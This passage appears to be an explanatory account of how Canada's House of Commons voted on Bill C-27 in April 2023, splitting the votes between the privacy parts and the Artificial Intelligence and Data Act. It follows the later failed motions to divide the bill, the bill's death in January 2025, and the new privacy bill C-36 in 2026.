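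Stephanie Kusie, a Conservative from Calgary, opened the last day with a speech mostly about foreign interference in elections, which she said the government's 2019 digital charter had failed to prevent. René Villemure of the Bloc asked her whether C-27 was still valid now that ChatGPT existed. She replied that there was "a lot of work to do".

The votes came four days later because of an order the House had adopted on 23 June 2022. The order moved most recorded divisions to the end of question period, when members were likely to be available. A division requested late on a Thursday was held on the next sitting day that was not a Friday, in this case Monday 24 April.

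### The results

At 3:13 p.m. Speaker Anthony Rota called the vote on the privacy parts, which carried by 205 to 109. The vote on AIDA followed, and the House of Commons' *Vote No. 301* (2023) gives the result as 203 to 112. The Liberals, the Bloc, the NDP and the Greens voted for both, and the Conservatives voted against both. Conservative Cheryl Gallant voted against the privacy parts, although she had wanted to send them to committee without AIDA. Villemure voted for AIDA despite being one of its harsher critics.

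Neither question mentioned part 4, on coming into force. After the second vote, Rota announced that the House had agreed to "the entirety of Bill C-27".

AIDA received two fewer yes votes and three more no votes than the privacy parts. The name lists in the House of Commons Hansard show that only one member changed sides, and the other differences come from members who took part in only one vote.

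| Member | Party | Parts 1 and 2 | AIDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Vuong | Independent | Yes | No |
| Parm Bains | Liberal | Yes | Did not vote |
| Arielle Kayabaga | Liberal | Yes | Did not vote |
| Hedy Fry | Liberal | Did not vote | Yes |
| Pierre Paul-Hus | Conservative | Did not vote | No |
| Karen Vecchio | Conservative | Did not vote | No |

If the five party members in this table had voted with their parties both times, the privacy parts would have carried by 206 to 111 and AIDA by 205 to 112. The remaining difference is due to Vuong, who represented a Toronto riding and voted for the privacy parts but against AIDA. Hansard records no reason for his switch.

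Another eight members did not take part in either vote because they had paired. In a pair, two members from opposite sides agree not to vote that day, so that their absences cancel out. Four Liberals had paired with three Bloc members and one Conservative. Because the Bloc supported the bill, its three pairs did not cancel out. Pairing therefore removed about seven votes from the yes side and one from the no side, far too few to affect either result.

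### What could have defeated AIDA

The 203 members who voted for AIDA were 147 Liberals, 28 Bloc members, 24 New Democrats, 2 Greens and 2 independents, Han Dong and Alain Rayes. Vuong and 111 Conservatives voted against it.

AIDA's margin was 91 votes. Each member who switched sides would have narrowed it by two, so 46 would have had to switch to defeat AIDA. Neither the Bloc nor the NDP had that many members, but together they had 52.

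| Change | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 112 | Carried |
| NDP votes no | 179 | 136 | Carried |
| Bloc votes no | 175 | 140 | Carried |
| Both abstain | 151 | 112 | Carried |
| Both vote no | 151 | 164 | Defeated |

To remove AIDA from the bill, the Bloc and most of the NDP would have had to vote with the Conservatives against its principle. Even if the Bloc and the NDP had both abstained, AIDA would have stayed in the bill. Both parties had serious complaints about AIDA, but they had said they would try to fix the bill in committee.

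The same two parties could also have defeated the privacy parts, by 161 to 153.

### One bill, one committee

Rota ended the proceedings by declaring the bill referred to the industry committee. *Journals No. 183* (House of Commons, 2023), the official record of the House's decisions, lists two divisions but only one referral.

The committee could hold separate hearings on AIDA and the privacy parts, and Rick Perkins later said he had been asking the chair to organise them that way. But the committee had to report both back together unless the House gave it an instruction allowing it to divide the bill.

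### Motion 426

On 15 June 2023, when the bill was still waiting for committee study, the Conservative Ryan Williams moved Motion 426, seconded by Perkins. The motion was an instruction that would have given the committee "the power to divide the bill into three pieces of legislation", according to the House of Commons' *Journals No. 214* (2023). The new privacy act would have become Bill C-27A, the tribunal act Bill C-27B and AIDA Bill C-27C.

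This went further than Rota's ruling, which had kept the privacy act and the tribunal together. Perkins argued that the tribunal needed its own study because law firms disagreed about whether it would speed up or slow down privacy cases. But the penalty system depended on the tribunal, so Parliament would have had to rewrite that system if C-27A had passed without C-27B.

The case for separating AIDA was stronger. Perkins said the government had taken a modest rewrite of the old privacy bill and "bolted on" AIDA. Williams added that AIDA covered harm to individuals but not collective harms, such as threats to democracy.

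Kevin Lamoureux, speaking for the government, called the motion a delaying tactic. He said the Conservatives wanted three bills so that they would have more to filibuster (openparliament.ca, *House of Commons Hansard #214 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*). The government had planned to pass a child care bill that day, and he said the bill had needed only about 20 more minutes. Perkins replied that the government had left C-27 off the agenda for months and was now complaining about time.

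Yves Perron of the Bloc also called the motion "a stunt to delay the agenda", although he understood the argument for dividing the bill. He thought the committee, which he described as "sovereign", should decide whether to divide it. But the committee could do so only if the House first adopted a motion like this one.

The timing gives some support to Lamoureux. The Conservatives had first moved to adopt a justice committee report on victims of crime, which the House approved that afternoon by 320 to 0. Debate on the report lasted until 1:12 p.m., and only then could Williams move Motion 426. The House had to stop at 2 p.m. for members' statements, and time ran out without a vote, with Lamoureux the last to speak. If the Conservatives' main aim had been to divide the bill, they could have started with Motion 426.

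### The debate of 30 November 2023

Williams tried again on 30 November, this time with Michelle Rempel Garner as seconder. The committee was by then hearing witnesses. According to the House of Commons' *Journals No. 259* (2023), the new instruction would have let the committee divide the bill in two, with the privacy parts in one bill and AIDA in the other. Rota had separated the same parts for the votes.

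The Conservatives also had new evidence from the committee. Williams said he had asked seven witnesses to rate AIDA from one to ten, and six had given it a one. That was an informal poll of people the committee had invited, but it suggests that the criticism went beyond the opposition parties. Rempel Garner pointed out that ChatGPT had been released exactly a year earlier. She wanted the privacy parts to proceed while the government went "back to the drawing board" on AIDA.

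She then said she wanted the House to vote on the instruction, but made the procedural mistake of moving "That the debate be now adjourned". The House rejected this by 203 to 112. When Lamoureux accused the Conservatives of playing games, she replied that he had misunderstood and that adjourning the debate would have allowed a vote on splitting the bill.

Adjourning a debate sets the question aside without deciding it. Lamoureux had used the same motion earlier that morning to stop a debate on the Royal Bank's proposed purchase of HSBC's Canadian business. Williams had complained that this "shut debate down" and prevented a vote on the merger, according to openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #259 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*. Rempel Garner could have moved that the question be now put to get a vote on dividing C-27.

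Lamoureux then moved that the House proceed to the orders of the day (government business). The motion carried by 171 to 145, ending the debate without a decision on the instruction. The Liberals had fewer than 171 members, and the NDP's Blake Desjarlais was among those who voted yes. NDP members may have supported the motion to reach the next item, a motion to introduce the government's economic legislation, Bill C-59, rather than because they opposed dividing C-27.

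### The NDP's attempt in December 2024

Just over a year later, on 10 December 2024, the NDP's Brian Masse moved an instruction nearly identical to Williams's. By then the committee's clause-by-clause examination of the bill had stalled. Masse said there were more than 200 amendments, and that the Liberals had talked through the last two meetings because they did not know what to do. The minister had promised further amendments, but the committee had not received them. His account is in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #386 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2024).

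Lamoureux acknowledged "an extensive filibuster" in committee but said opposition members had taken part too. He argued that dividing the bill could prevent one half from passing. That was true, but keeping the halves together meant that a dispute over either could stop both.

Masse's motion had a different weakness. He said the main unresolved issue was the tribunal, which was in part 2. Dividing the bill as he proposed would have moved AIDA into its own bill and left the committee with less to study, but the dispute over the tribunal would have stayed with the privacy act.

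Sébastien Lemire of the Bloc, who had been on the committee a year earlier, asked why the government had not replaced the bill once ChatGPT made it outdated. Masse said the two had discussed dividing it at the time, as a fallback. He thought perhaps they should have been "more forceful instead of trying to co-operate". As in June 2023, the debate had started less than an hour before members' statements, and Lamoureux was still speaking as 2 p.m. approached. The bill had not been divided when the session ended four weeks later.

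### Bill C-22 in 2026

In June 2026 the House voted against dividing a different bill, C-22, which dealt with lawful access, meaning the powers of police and other authorities to obtain digital information. Conservative Cathay Wagantall had proposed the division in an amendment to the government's timetable for the bill. According to the House of Commons' *Vote No. 171* (2026), the amendment would have split C-22 into one bill on access to information and another on the obligations of electronic service providers.

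The instructions on C-27 would only have allowed a committee to divide the bill, whereas Wagantall's amendment would have divided C-22 immediately and given each half its own schedule. The access bill could have passed the House that week, while the committee would have had to wait until 21 September to begin the other bill and then hear at least six more hours of testimony. Villemure had suggested something similar for C-27.

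The House defeated the amendment on 17 June by 171 to 151. The Conservatives, the Bloc and Elizabeth May of the Greens supported it, while the Liberals and the NDP opposed it.

### The end of Bill C-27

Committee study of C-27 had begun by late September 2023, five months after the referral. On 28 September, opposition members stopped the hearing just after the Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, finished his opening remarks. They passed a motion demanding the text of amendments that Champagne had promised, according to Tech Newsday's *Champagne squeezed to produce proposed amendments on privacy, AI bills* (2023). The committee never finished its work. AIDA and the privacy parts were still one bill, so both died when the session ended on 6 January 2025.

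The government introduced a new privacy bill, C-36, on 15 June 2026. It would recognise privacy as a fundamental right, as the Conservatives had wanted C-27 to do, and let people ask companies to delete their data. It would also set higher standards for handling children's data and create a new regulator for both privacy and online safety. Before the bill was introduced, Global News' *Liberals to introduce privacy reform bill expected to address AI, data* (2026) suggested it would also cover AI. But the Canadian Press summary of 15 June, in CP24's *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026), describes only the privacy measures and the regulator, not a replacement for AIDA.
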